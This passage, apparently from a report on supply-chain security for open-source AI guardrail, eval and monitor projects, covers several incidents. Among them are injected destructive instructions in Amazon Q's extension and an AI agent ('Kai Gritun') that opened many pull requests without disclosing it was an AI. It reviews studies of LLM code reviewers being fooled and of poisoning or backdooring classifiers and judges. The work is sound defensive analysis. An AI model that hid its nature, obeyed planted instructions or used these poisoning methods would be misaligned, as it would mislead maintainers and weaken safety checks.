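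The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The team learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze the release by 13:23. Removing the Docker images took almost another hour because the people with access were asleep. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Someone was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. Australian police have charged two men they believe belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

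This attack and the Trivy attack both depended on a credential that a team knew, or should have known, was exposed. After October, LiteLLM's staff began revoking every token the company had, whether or not they thought the attacker could have reached it.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS develops the assistant's add-on for the code editor VS Code in a public repository, where anyone can open a pull request. Version 1.84.0 of the add-on, released on 17 July 2025, contained an outsider's instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS stated in its security bulletin that a syntax error had kept the instructions from running and that no customers were harmed.

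The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the attack began with a pull request from an account with no special access. AWS blamed an access token with excessive permissions in the settings of its build service. These explanations are compatible, because a second AWS bulletin describes how the build service could automatically run code from a pull request, and how that code could obtain the token and use it to write to the repository. An outsider's change therefore reached users, but apparently no reviewer accepted it, since the pull request did its damage as soon as the build service ran it.

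PyPI advises maintainers to avoid automated jobs that an attacker can trigger, especially with inputs the attacker controls. The risk is greater for a project that accepts evals from strangers, because running the contributed code is the natural way to test it.

Researchers alerted AWS on 23 July, six days after the release. AWS cancelled the credentials, removed the text and issued version 1.85.0. By then, developers had installed the add-on more than 950,000 times across all versions, but it is unclear how many received the bad one. The PyPI packages were caught within hours. One likely reason this attack took longer to detect is that the instructions never ran, so users had nothing to notice.

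### Kai Gritun, February 2026

An AI agent called "Kai Gritun" has a GitHub account dating from 1 February 2026. Within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories. The security firm Socket, which publicised the case, counted 23 commits that were accepted into 22 projects. The agent's GitHub profile did not disclose that it was an AI. This became known when it emailed Nolan Lawson, a Socket engineer who maintains the PouchDB database, and introduced itself as an autonomous agent. It offered to contribute and cited pull requests that another project had merged. It also advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a platform for running personal AI agents. Nobody reported anything malicious in its code.

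One can read this as a success. Maintainers reviewed the fixes, judged some useful and merged those, which presumably improved their software. If a change is correct and a competent person has checked it, it hardly matters who or what wrote it.

Socket was more worried. It saw an account gaining trust much faster than is usual in open-source projects, and pointed out that whoever controls such an account could later use that trust to gain influence or money. By comparison, Jia Tan took 14 months to go from a first patch to merging changes directly.

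The comparison with Jia Tan is limited, because the 23 commits were spread across 22 projects and a single merged fix gives its author no power over a project. But a GitHub profile shows all of someone's accepted work in one place. A maintainer of a small guardrail library who glanced at this one would have seen a contributor whose work 22 other projects had accepted. That record used to be decent evidence of commitment, because it took a person months of spare time to produce. An agent can now produce it in two weeks, so it is much weaker evidence, even if every fix is good.

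### Which routes careful review could have stopped

| Route | Cases | Could careful review of contributions have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Guardrails AI; LiteLLM in October; Amazon Q, after a pull request exposed a token | No. The attacker published directly or overrode the reviewers |
| Compromised dependency | LiteLLM in March, through Trivy | No. The harmful change was in another project's code |
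| Accepted contribution | xz-utils; Kai Gritun's fixes, which were harmless | Sometimes, if the reviewer understands what the change does |

Reading pull requests more carefully would not have prevented any of the four malicious releases of AI tools, but review can still help. In October the approval rules at LiteLLM forced the attacker to take a step that left a clear record, and an alert on that step might have stopped the release. A second reader could also have spotted several of the weak points, such as an over-powerful token in Amazon's build settings. A change to such settings may deserve more review time than a much longer change to the tool itself.

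The table is also a poor guide to how often attackers use each route. A thief with a stolen token has to act before somebody cancels it, and malware that runs on tens of thousands of computers gets noticed within hours, but a patient contributor can wait. Attacks through accepted contributions are therefore probably underrepresented among known cases, though nobody can estimate by how much from these reports.

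### No known case of a sabotaged rule, dataset or scorer

The attackers behind the PyPI releases wanted credentials, and the text in Amazon's add-on called for destruction. None of these attackers tried to weaken a safety check. There appears to be no public case of a guardrail, eval or monitor project accepting a change designed to weaken a detection rule, dataset or scorer.

Such sabotage may really be rare. Stolen credentials are useful immediately, as the October attack showed, but a hole in a guardrail is useful only to someone who plans to attack a system that relies on it. That person might also find it easier to bypass the guardrail without sabotaging it.

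But the absence of reports is weak evidence, because people found the known attacks through symptoms that this kind of sabotage, such as making a rule's exception slightly too broad, would not produce. McMahon's computer ran out of memory, and the Guardrails AI release downloaded a program from an unfamiliar address, which is the sort of behaviour security researchers look for in new packages.

Someone who came across the rule would probably take it for a mistake, fix it and move on. At least 11 of the 17 posts in LiteLLM's public list of incidents describe ordinary faults. In one of these, some set-ups of LiteLLM copied users' secret keys into the logs along with a guardrail's result, so anyone with access to the logs could read them. The team reported the fault in March 2026 and gave its duration as "Unknown". Nothing suggests that anyone planted it, but a planted fault could have looked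 the same.

Suppose people recognise and publicise only one in 50 acts of sabotage like this (an invented figure, though perhaps not far-fetched). If there had been ten so far, the chance that we would have heard of none of them is 0.98^10, or about 82%.

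## Experiments on how well reviewers spot malicious changes

Known attacks provide little evidence of how often a reviewer would catch a malicious change just by reading it. Researchers have tested this on Linux kernel maintainers, volunteers and, more recently, language models. None of these experiments was designed to test the review of guardrails, evals or monitors, so the results apply to those tools only to the extent that reviewing their code is like reviewing the code in the experiments.

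### The "hypocrite commits"

The best-known experiment tested reviewers on a live project without their knowledge. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, sent patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, under two false names. They called the patches "hypocrite commits", changes that seem to fix something small but introduce a worse problem.

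In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu concluded that a malicious contributor could get serious memory errors into the kernel this way. They argued that anyone may send a patch, that maintainers have far too many to read, and that the code is too complex for a reviewer to foresee every consequence of a change. They also collected 138 past vulnerabilities that small patches had introduced by accident. These illustrate how review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because all 138 had got past review. For one type of memory error, Wu and Lu estimated that reviewers catch only about 19% of cases when the patch involves code that runs in parallel.

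They recommended better tools for testing patches, closer attention to unknown contributors and more support for maintainers. They also wanted contributors to promise not to introduce bugs on purpose, though an attacker would presumably make the same promise.

The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, gives the fullest account of what happened to the patches in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021). The report covers five patches. According to the researchers, one of them was a genuine fix that they accidentally sent under the false name James Bond.

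| What the researchers sent | First reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A change meant to be faulty that was in fact valid | After 7 days | A maintainer accepted it. Developers removed it in 2021 because of the false name |
| A copy of an earlier bad patch | After 7 hours | Maintainers recognised it as invalid and refused it |
| An incorrect fix | After 4.5 hours | A reviewer explained how to correct it, and the sender ignored the advice |
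| An incorrect fix to a driver | After 6 days | The maintainer explained the error, and the sender apologised |
| The genuine fix sent by accident | None | The maintainer ignored it, since developers already knew the name was false |

The board concluded that kernel developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch, and that the review process had "worked as intended".

Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, describe the procedure differently from the board. They write that each of the three incorrect patches changed fewer than five lines, and that whenever a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers immediately pointed out the bug and supplied a proper fix. According to the board, the maintainers found the problems themselves. The board's account is easier to check because it links to the emails.

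### The objection about consent

A conference had already accepted the paper when the objections began. *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* (Corbet, 2021) quotes the organisers as saying that the paper's four reviewers had placed it in the top 5% of submissions. In a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two others asked the organisers to reconsider. They objected that the researchers had experimented on people with no sign of ethical approval, and that those people were already overburdened.

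Wu and Lu did not consult their university's ethics board beforehand because they did not consider the work research on humans. When they later did, the board agreed and exempted the study. They admitted in the FAQ that they had wasted maintainers' time.

In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the research group explained that it had not asked permission because maintainers who knew about the study "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches", which is a real difficulty for this kind of experiment.

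The argument continued in the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a notice on a Linux news site. One of the people behind the letter of objection argued that wasted time counts as harm, and that research that deceives its subjects needs close independent oversight. Another reader thought this was overblown and compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff. A third replied that someone senior authorises those emails, and that staff have usually agreed to terms that allow them.

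An open-source project could copy that arrangement. Its leaders could approve a test, and its reviewers could agree months ahead to receive a few planted changes without knowing when. The reviewers might be a little more alert than usual, but that would be unlikely to last a whole year.

Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April 2021, saying they had studied the kernel community without appropriate consent and approval. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) still name the affair among the incidents behind the growing interest in research ethics at security conferences.

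### Why three patches supported opposite lessons

The board judged the review process by whether a faulty patch had reached the kernel, while the researchers cared whether the maintainers had noticed the bug they had planted. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes LWN's finding that three patches contained real bugs and that maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because of those bugs. The board can count a patch rejected for some other fault as a success, even though the researchers can count it as a miss.

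The researchers and a reviewer disagreed about whether one of the planted bugs was real. In *Looking back at the UMN episode*, error27 (2021), a kernel developer who had reviewed one of the patches, recalls that the researchers credited him with finding some errors but told him he had missed the planted one. He replied that it was not a bug, because another part of the program kept the memory in use, but they still thought it was. The patch that turned out to be valid also casts doubt on the researchers' judgement of what was a bug, since they had evidently misunderstood the code they were trying to break.

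Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, objects that three submissions are too few for any meaningful statistics. A review process that catches only half of all such patches would still catch all three one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so a perfect score is compatible with quite poor review.

The senders were also unusually easy to suspect. Once developers had recognized one patch from James Bond as malicious, they had good reason to distrust the next. By contrast, Jia Tan had done more than two years of useful work under that name before sending the malicious xz commits.

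### Reading 435 commits again

The clean-up produced the most informative numbers. In April 2021, after seven months of silence, members of the same research group sent the kernel a handful of poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, took them for another experiment. He asked developers to refuse all contributions from the university and began re-reviewing those already accepted. The board thanked the developers who helped, and a commenter on LWN counted 85 of them.

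A review of 435 commits found that 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing or removing, and 25 had been faulty but were already fixed by other developers. Of the rest, 12 changed code that no longer existed, nine predated the research group, and one was faulty and its author had asked to withdraw it.

The 39 include the only "hypocrite" patch that a maintainer merged, and it was valid. That leaves 64 faulty commits, about 15% of the total. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that its researchers sent all their patches outside the August 2020 study in good faith, and the board found nothing to contradict this.

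These are honest mistakes that got through ordinary review, and 38 of them were still in the kernel when the re-review began. That gives little reason for confidence that the same process would stop a skilled attacker. We can't calculate a detection rate from them, because nobody counted the faulty patches from this group that maintainers had refused, and some of the 64 may have been trivial. But they are a far larger sample than three, and nobody made them to prove a point.

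The re-review was also a false alarm. In *Re*, a reply to the board's report on the kernel mailing list, Machek (2021) pointed out that there had been no deception in 2021, yet a message from 29 April still described the university's commits as submitted in "bad faith". He noted that the researchers had apologised, and he asked whether the kernel developers owed them an apology too.

### Warnings and checklists

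Other researchers have avoided the consent problem by recruiting people who know they are in a study. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2022), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, summarise an online experiment in which Braz and colleagues had 150 developers review code containing a vulnerability. They gave one group no special instructions, asked a second to review the code from a security perspective, and gave a third the same request plus a security checklist. Developers asked to consider security were more likely to find the vulnerability, but the checklist brought no significant further improvement.

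The request takes little effort to adopt, since it adds one sentence to a project's review instructions. Its effect might fade if reviewers saw the same sentence on every pull request, which a one-off experiment can't rule out. The experiment could also easily have missed a modest gain from checklists, because it split 150 people into three groups. A study of students by Rong and colleagues did find that checklists helped them during review.

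Two experiments on writing code fit the same pattern. Naiakshina and colleagues had 40 computer science students write code that handled passwords, and told only half of them that security mattered. The group that wasn't told did not store the passwords securely. People apparently don't think about security unless somebody brings it up, even when the task involves passwords.

Papotti and colleagues planned an experiment to test whether reviewers can tell a correct security patch from an incorrect one, a task close to a maintainer's work. They chose patches written by automatic repair tools. Such patches often pass every test without fixing the bug. On one collection of 395 bugs, the best tool correctly fixed only 54, even when given the exact location of each bug.

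In the design, students get 90 minutes of training on vulnerabilities. A week later they learn to use the review software, and in a three-hour session they label each suggested patch as correct, partially correct or wrong. They are then told which of the tools specialise in security, though half the students get false information, and all of them may change their answers.

The 2022 paper is a registered report, which sets out the design and predictions before the experiment. Papotti and colleagues predicted that reviewers would recognise wrong patches more easily than correct ones, but would accept partially correct patches as correct as often as fully correct ones. They also expected reviewers to support a patch more when it carried the "security tool" label, whether or not the label was true. Finally, they predicted that people would find more vulnerabilities in a fragment of a file than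 in the whole file, which is the usual argument for keeping changes small.

These are only predictions. The one about partially correct patches matters most for guardrails, because a detection rule that blocks only the obvious cases is a partially correct patch.

### Language models and problems spread over several changes

According to *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026), only "luck and manual review" stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used projects. Both are scarce, so many projects now also have a language model read each pull request.

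The eight malicious xz commits came at the end of a long run of harmless ones. Wang, Cheng and Xie (*PRWeaver*, 2026) tested whether automated reviewers can spot a problem that an attacker spreads over several plausible changes. Their benchmark has 208 attacks on ten real projects, nearly all of them web software written in Python. Most attacks had two or three parts. The researchers ran a program to confirm that each attack worked, and two people checked that each change looked plausible.

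The researchers tested six combinations of reviewing tool and model on every attack, presenting each attack in four ways. A detection counted only if the review described the actual security problem and linked it to one of the malicious changes.

| Model and tool | One pull request | Split up | Split up, with 16 harmless pull requests in between | Each part combined with a genuine change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
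| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 79% | 79% | 66% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 67% | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Copilot | 64% | 65% | 59% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Copilot | 61% | 62% | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCodeReview | 56% | 60% | 55% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCodeReview | 42% | 47% | 34% | 29% |

Splitting an attack across several pull requests did not hide it. If anything, detection rose slightly, perhaps because each extra pull request gave the reviewer another chance to catch it. Surrounding the malicious parts with harmless work hid them better, especially when both were in the same pull request under a description that plausibly covered both.

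Reviewing many pull requests at once caused by far the biggest drop in detection. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, and with 24 harmless pull requests mixed in, the three tools caught 50–60% of the attacks when they reviewed one pull request at a time, but 16–22% when they reviewed the whole batch together. A project that uses such a tool should therefore run it on every pull request rather than rely on a single pass over everything before a release. The tool should also be able to look up earlier changes, since removing that access lowered the detection rate by another 4 to 11 percentage points.

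Some attacks got through even though the reviewer had read the relevant lines. In one case, two changes each weakened a login safeguard. The model described both accurately but took them for deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience, and did not flag them. A human reviewer could easily make the same mistake, because safety tools contain many legitimate trade-offs of this kind, including every exception to a guardrail rule.

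Wang and colleagues ran each test only once. They also report no false positive rate, so a tool could have done well in the table while giving a dozen useless warnings for each correct one. Most of the models were small and cheap, and the best models of late 2026 would probably catch more, though how much more is hard to guess. Within Claude Code, moving from Haiku 4.5 to the larger Sonnet 4.6 added 12 points for attacks in a single pull request, but only one point when harmless pull requests came in between.

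### Refusing a change for the wrong reason

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, asked whether an automated review tool that rejects a malicious pull request has found the flaw that makes it dangerous. If the tool objects to something else, the contributor may fix that and resubmit with the real flaw still in place.

They compared two tools on 31 malicious pull requests. CodeRabbit is a commercial product with more than 300,000 installations on GitHub, and PRGuard is their own system, here running on DeepSeek v4-pro. CodeRabbit refused 24 of the 31 and named the right flaw in 16, while PRGuard refused 22 and named the right flaw in 22.

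Of the 31 cases, 12 were vulnerabilities that PRGuard had already discovered in real projects, using a different model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection favours their system. Separating these 12 cases from the other 19 changes the results considerably.

| | CodeRabbit refused | CodeRabbit named the flaw | PRGuard refused | PRGuard named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 cases from project histories | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
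| 12 cases that PRGuard had discovered | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

On the 19 cases from project histories, the tools identified the right flaw equally often. PRGuard's entire lead comes from the cases it had originally found itself. The study is therefore poor evidence that PRGuard is the better tool, but it shows that a widely used reviewer can reject a bad change for an irrelevant reason, and that the share of such rejections varies a lot with the kind of flaw.

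CodeRabbit did worst on the 14 changes that lacked a necessary check. It refused nine of them but named the missing check in only three. Nine of the 14 were again PRGuard's own discoveries. CodeRabbit also identified none of the seven flaws for which the evidence was in files the pull request hadn't touched, compared with 16 of the other 24. A contribution that opens a new route to the model and bypasses the existing guardrail would be a flaw of this sort. Nothing in the changed lines looks wrong, so the reviewer has to compare them with how the older routes work.

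Chen and colleagues measured false positives by giving PRGuard 50 harmless pull requests, most of them complete fixes for the flaws in the malicious ones. It wrongly refused four with DeepSeek v4-pro (8%) and five with GPT-5.5 (10%). CodeRabbit refused none, but they tried it on only six. When they ran PRGuard twice on the same 44 pull requests, its decision changed on up to a quarter of them.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that persuasive descriptions can also sway automated reviewers into approving vulnerable changes. Hiding the description from the reviewer restored detection in every affected case. But a reviewer who doesn't know what a change is for can't judge whether it does that job. It would be sensible to run the automated review on the code alone, then have a person compare the description with the code.

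The same study shows why detection rates should be reported with false positive rates. Alexopoulos and colleagues showed six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. With neutral instructions, five of the six flagged more than 95% of the vulnerable files, but they also flagged 88–97% of the fixed ones. Some of those flags may have been right about other defects. Even so, a flag from these models was almost no evidence of whether the known vulnerability was present. Depending on the model, 46–71% of the correct flags on vulnerable files came with a wrong reason.

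### What false alarms cost a volunteer

As with the search for people like Jia Tan, most flags on code will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose that one contribution in 1,000 is malicious, and that a project has a checker with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. (All three numbers are invented, though the last two are not far from what the better tools achieved.) On average, 1,000 contributions would divide up like this:

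| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.8 | 49.95 | 50.75 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 949.05 | 949.25 |
| All contributions | 1 | 999 | 1,000 |

The checker raises about 51 flags, and only 0.8 ÷ 50.75 of them, or about 1.6%, are true.

If a volunteer needs 20 minutes to check each flag, the 51 flags take about 17 hours, or more than eight weeks at two hours a week. Catching each real attack would take about 63 flags and 21 hours, and many volunteers would start dismissing flags unread long before then. Around 50 harmless contributions would also come under suspicion, as the Minnesota patches did.

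The checker is still useful because it saves about 95% of the 333 hours needed to give all 1,000 contributions the same 20 minutes, and it catches four attacks in five. It works well for deciding what to read first, but it is a very poor basis for accusing anyone.

A busy project gains more from fewer false alarms than from a higher detection rate. If the checker caught every attack, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 1.6% to 2%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would leave about six flags, 14% of them correct, and the volunteer could review them all in two hours.

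Small tests give only rough estimates of false positive rates. PRGuard wrongly refused four of 50 test cases, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19% (95% confidence interval). For 1,000 contributions, checking would take roughly 8 hours at the low end of that range and 64 at the high end. The test cases were mostly repairs to security-sensitive code, so the rate for everyday changes could be different.

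CodeRabbit named the wrong flaw in a third of its correct refusals. A volunteer could spend 20 minutes checking the stated flaw, find it harmless and approve a malicious change. If that happened with a third of the true flags in the example, the checker would effectively catch 53% of attacks instead of 80%.

However, reviewing contributions wrongly flagged as malicious may still uncover bugs. About 15% of the re-examined kernel commits were faulty, though none of the faults was deliberate. If the 50 harmless contributions flagged in the example were faulty at the same rate, and the volunteer noticed the mistakes, they would also find seven or eight bugs in the 17 hours.

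## Experiments on tampered training and test data

A reviewer can, at least in principle, read a changed line of code and work out what it will do, but a dataset does nothing until someone trains a model on it, and its effect then depends on everything else in the training mix. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors in AI systems, points out that security tools can flag modified code, whereas tampered data becomes part of a model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious mark.

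Each tampered example can also look harmless on its own. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that gives a model a favourable attitude to a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. The tampered examples read like short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, and even a language model given a full description of the attack could not reliably pick them out. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

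### Files that run code when opened

Some data and model files are dangerous even before training starts, because opening them runs instructions stored inside. The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which many people have used for model weights (the numbers a model learns). A maintainer who loads a contributed pickle file just to inspect it may run an attacker's program.

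Safer formats hold only data. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores arrays of numbers with their names and shapes, and CSV, JSON and Parquet serve a similar purpose for datasets. A project can automatically reject all other formats, which takes reviewers almost no time. The rule also has to cover loading scripts, since some models and datasets come with their own, and a script can do anything a pickle file can. These restrictions don't make the contents trustworthy, because a safetensors file can still hold a backdoored classifier.

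### How many bad examples are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether poisoning a larger model takes proportionally more tampered data. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data that the attacker controlled, which made large models seem fairly safe because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 tampered documents into the training data. They also varied the amount of clean text somewhat and ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

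One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The behaviour was very simple. The model produced gibberish when a particular phrase appeared and otherwise wrote normally. Souly and colleagues chose this partly because they could measure it during training. They saw the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned (trained further) two chat models to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. For one of the chat models, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They did not test whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training, and more training on clean text slowly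 weakened the language-switching one.

A small percentage of outside data is therefore poor reassurance. Suppose a dataset grows from 10,000 examples to a million while the outsiders' share falls from 5% to 0.5%. The number of outside examples still rises from 500 to 5,000. If an attack needs 250 examples regardless of the dataset's size, the attacker now has to supply only one in 20 of the outside examples instead of one in two.

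The figure of 250 is not a safety limit for guardrails, because the number needed could be higher or lower. Some guardrail classifiers are much smaller than any model in the experiment, learn from a few thousand labelled examples, and choose between two labels instead of writing text. Checking by hand is also more realistic with so few examples. If 250 examples in a set of 5,000 had been tampered with, a random sample of 100 would contain about five of them, although the reader would still have to recognise them.

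*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Constitutional classifiers are guardrail models that Anthropic trains to enforce a written set of rules. A small, constant number of tampered examples was again enough to install a backdoor, whatever the size of the training set. The backdoor tended to make the classifier less robust in some conditions, so a tester who tries to get past the guardrail in ordinary ways might notice a problem.

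For other attacks, the percentage of tampered examples matters rather than the number. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 tampered examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. Keeping the outsiders' share of the data small offers some protection against that attack, but a maintainer can't know in advance which sort of attack to expect.

### Tampering with judges

A corrupted LLM judge can distort the results of every model it grades. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes an experiment by Tong and colleagues in which tampering with 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score it gave the attacker's model. An attacker with full control of the judge's weights could raise that score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. In the same experiment, backdoored guardrails passed toxic text as safe 83.9% of the time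 according to the survey's main text, or 89% according to its summary table.

Al Masoud and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score does not prove that a judge is sound. In one study they cover, Ding and colleagues changed only the rubric (the written grading instructions), not the training data. The judge still did well on its usual benchmark, but its accuracy fell by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and up to 27.9% on harm. Independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics better than the originals.

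In a contributed eval, a rubric may be a few paragraphs of reasonable-sounding English. A reviewer who read Ding's new wording and re-ran the benchmark would probably have approved it. A better check is to collect answers on the eval's own subject, have people grade them, and run them through the judge before and after the change. This would also expose some ordinary wrong answers in the test set. The collected answers should include a few absurd ones, because in another study in the survey, judges gave credit to trivial inputs such as punctuation marks up to 80% of the time.

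### Provenance records

One precaution that takes little effort is to record where each example came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping a stable address and a date for collected data, the name of the model for machine-written data, and a log of every later filter or edit. They also recommend having more than one person approve changes to a dataset and regularly checking its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A project that loads its data from a sharing site can get some of this protection by pinning the dataset to an exact version.

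These proposals come without test results. A record of who supplied each row, and when, can't show that a stranger's examples are bad, so it helps mainly after a problem is discovered. If a contributor turns out to be malicious or careless, the maintainers can find every row that person supplied, delete those rows and retrain. Without a record, they may have to discard the whole dataset. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures slow people down, but adding two columns for a name and a date takes almost no effort.

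The name of the generating model is worth keeping because a model can pick up traits from text written by a closely related model, even when the text is unrelated to those traits. Banerjee and Aarne describe this effect as limited to models that share a base. But the attack in *Phantom Transfer* worked between models from different companies, so data from an unrelated model may still be unsafe.

### Duplicates, outliers and filters

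A duplicate check looks for examples that repeat or nearly repeat one another. It is quick and finds honest mistakes, such as a batch submitted twice or training examples that also appear in the test set. It may also catch crude poisoning. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10% of a 10,000-example dataset and wants the model to produce one fixed sentence. Over three passes through the data, the model trains on that sentence 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times. Counting repeated answers before training would make the sentence easy to spot.

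An outlier check looks for examples that differ from the rest, for instance in their word frequencies or in a numerical summary of their meaning. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that a word-frequency check and an LLM filter can stop standard poisoning attacks, but neither stopped their own attack. None of the 11 defences they tried, including a control that deleted a random tenth of the data, reliably removed the attack's effect. Some of the defences were unrealistically strong, such as a classifier trained on labelled samples of the attack itself. It sorted examples into five classes with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

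The test was harsh in one respect, because most of the datasets consisted entirely of the attacker's examples. A bad batch added to a large, trusted dataset can at least be compared with the rest of the data.

Banerjee and Aarne explain why filtering is hard for the largest models. If 250 documents are enough for an attack and a filter catches 99.9% of bad ones, an attacker needs to plant 250,000. That is only about 0.0003% of the text they assume for a very large model. They also assume that the filter never throws away good data, which they admit is unrealistic.

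The same arithmetic works out much better for a small project, where a maintainer would certainly notice 250,000 new examples in a guardrail dataset. Even a filter that catches 80% of bad examples would force the attacker to submit 1,250 instead of 250. These figures hold only for attacks that the filter can recognise, and *Phantom Transfer* gives reason not to rely on that. Filters can also break, or an attacker may tamper with them, so Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples to check whether the filter still catches them.

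### Rewriting the data before training

A project can have a language model rewrite every example, instead of looking for bad ones, in the hope of destroying whatever carries the backdoor. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this in *Be Kind, Rewrite* against five known backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In their preferred version, the rewriting model also sees a few similar, harmless examples as a guide. Attack success in the table is how often the trigger still produced harmful behaviour, averaged over all attacks and models. The times are for a single attack on one model, including training and testing.

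| Defence | When it acts | Attack success | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 4.68 |
| Rewriting with harmless examples as a guide | Before training | 30.7% | 6.48 |
| Rewriting without a guide | Before training | 40.2% | 5.34 |
| CROW, a modified training method | During training | 68.6% | 9.15 |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words in answers | During use | 49.0% | 33.67 |
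| Storing the model's numbers less precisely | After training | 71.5% | 4.65 |

Guided rewriting did best on average. It added 38.5% to the total time and did not lower the models' average scores on seven ordinary benchmarks. But the trigger still worked almost a third of the time, and 44.6% of the time on one model, which is far too often to call the data clean.

Rewriting also helped against poisoning that needs no trigger. One model complied with about 2% of harmful requests at the start and 72% after training on a dataset in which one example in 50 was malicious. With guided rewriting, it complied with 33%. *Phantom Transfer* is again the known exception, because its attack survived when another model paraphrased every answer in the data.

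A guardrail project would face a further difficulty because Halloran and Bhatt designed their method to turn harmful text into harmless text, and a guardrail classifier has to learn from harmful text. If the rewriter softened a dangerous request but left its label as "harmful", it would create a new labelling error. Plain paraphrasing might avoid this by keeping the meaning, but it left attack success at 41% in the same tests, which did not include guardrail data.

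### Training with and without the contribution

A more direct check is to train one version of the model with the contributed examples and one without, then compare them on tests the contributor has never seen. This may take little compute for a small classifier, but a second training run is usually infeasible for a large model. Each version also needs several runs, because training twice on identical data can give slightly different models. If a guardrail catches 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts without the contribution and 940 with it, chance could easily explain the difference.

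This comparison should be good at finding mislabelled or useless data, but it is a weak test for backdoors. The poisoned chat models that Souly and colleagues trained behaved normally without the trigger and did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned on clean data.

The version with the contribution should use the project's full dataset, not just the contributed part. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor when combined with clean data. A batch that passed last year may therefore need retesting if the rest of the dataset has changed.

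Signals inside a trained model can sometimes reveal a problem before its answers do. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines models that become broadly misaligned after training on incorrect data. With a dataset of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared in tests only once the share of incorrect data reached a threshold between 25% and 75%. An internal signal was already active at 5%, when the tests still showed 0% misalignment. To use such a signal, a project needs access to the model's internals and someone who knows what to look for.

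Questioning the finished model takes less expertise. Draganov and colleagues tried both an automated auditor that questions a model at length and simple questions about its preferences. These audits sometimes exposed the tampering, but they did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect poisoned models, includes a case closer to what a guardrail does, in which a trigger makes the model classify harmful prompts as safe.

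### Detection at run time

The last chance to catch a backdoor is when someone triggers it. ConfGuard monitors the probability a model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. When a model reproduces a sentence that appeared thousands of times in its training data, it assigns every token a probability close to 100%, while ordinary writing has points where several continuations are plausible. ConfGuard raises an alarm after more than ten tokens in a row with probabilities above 99%.

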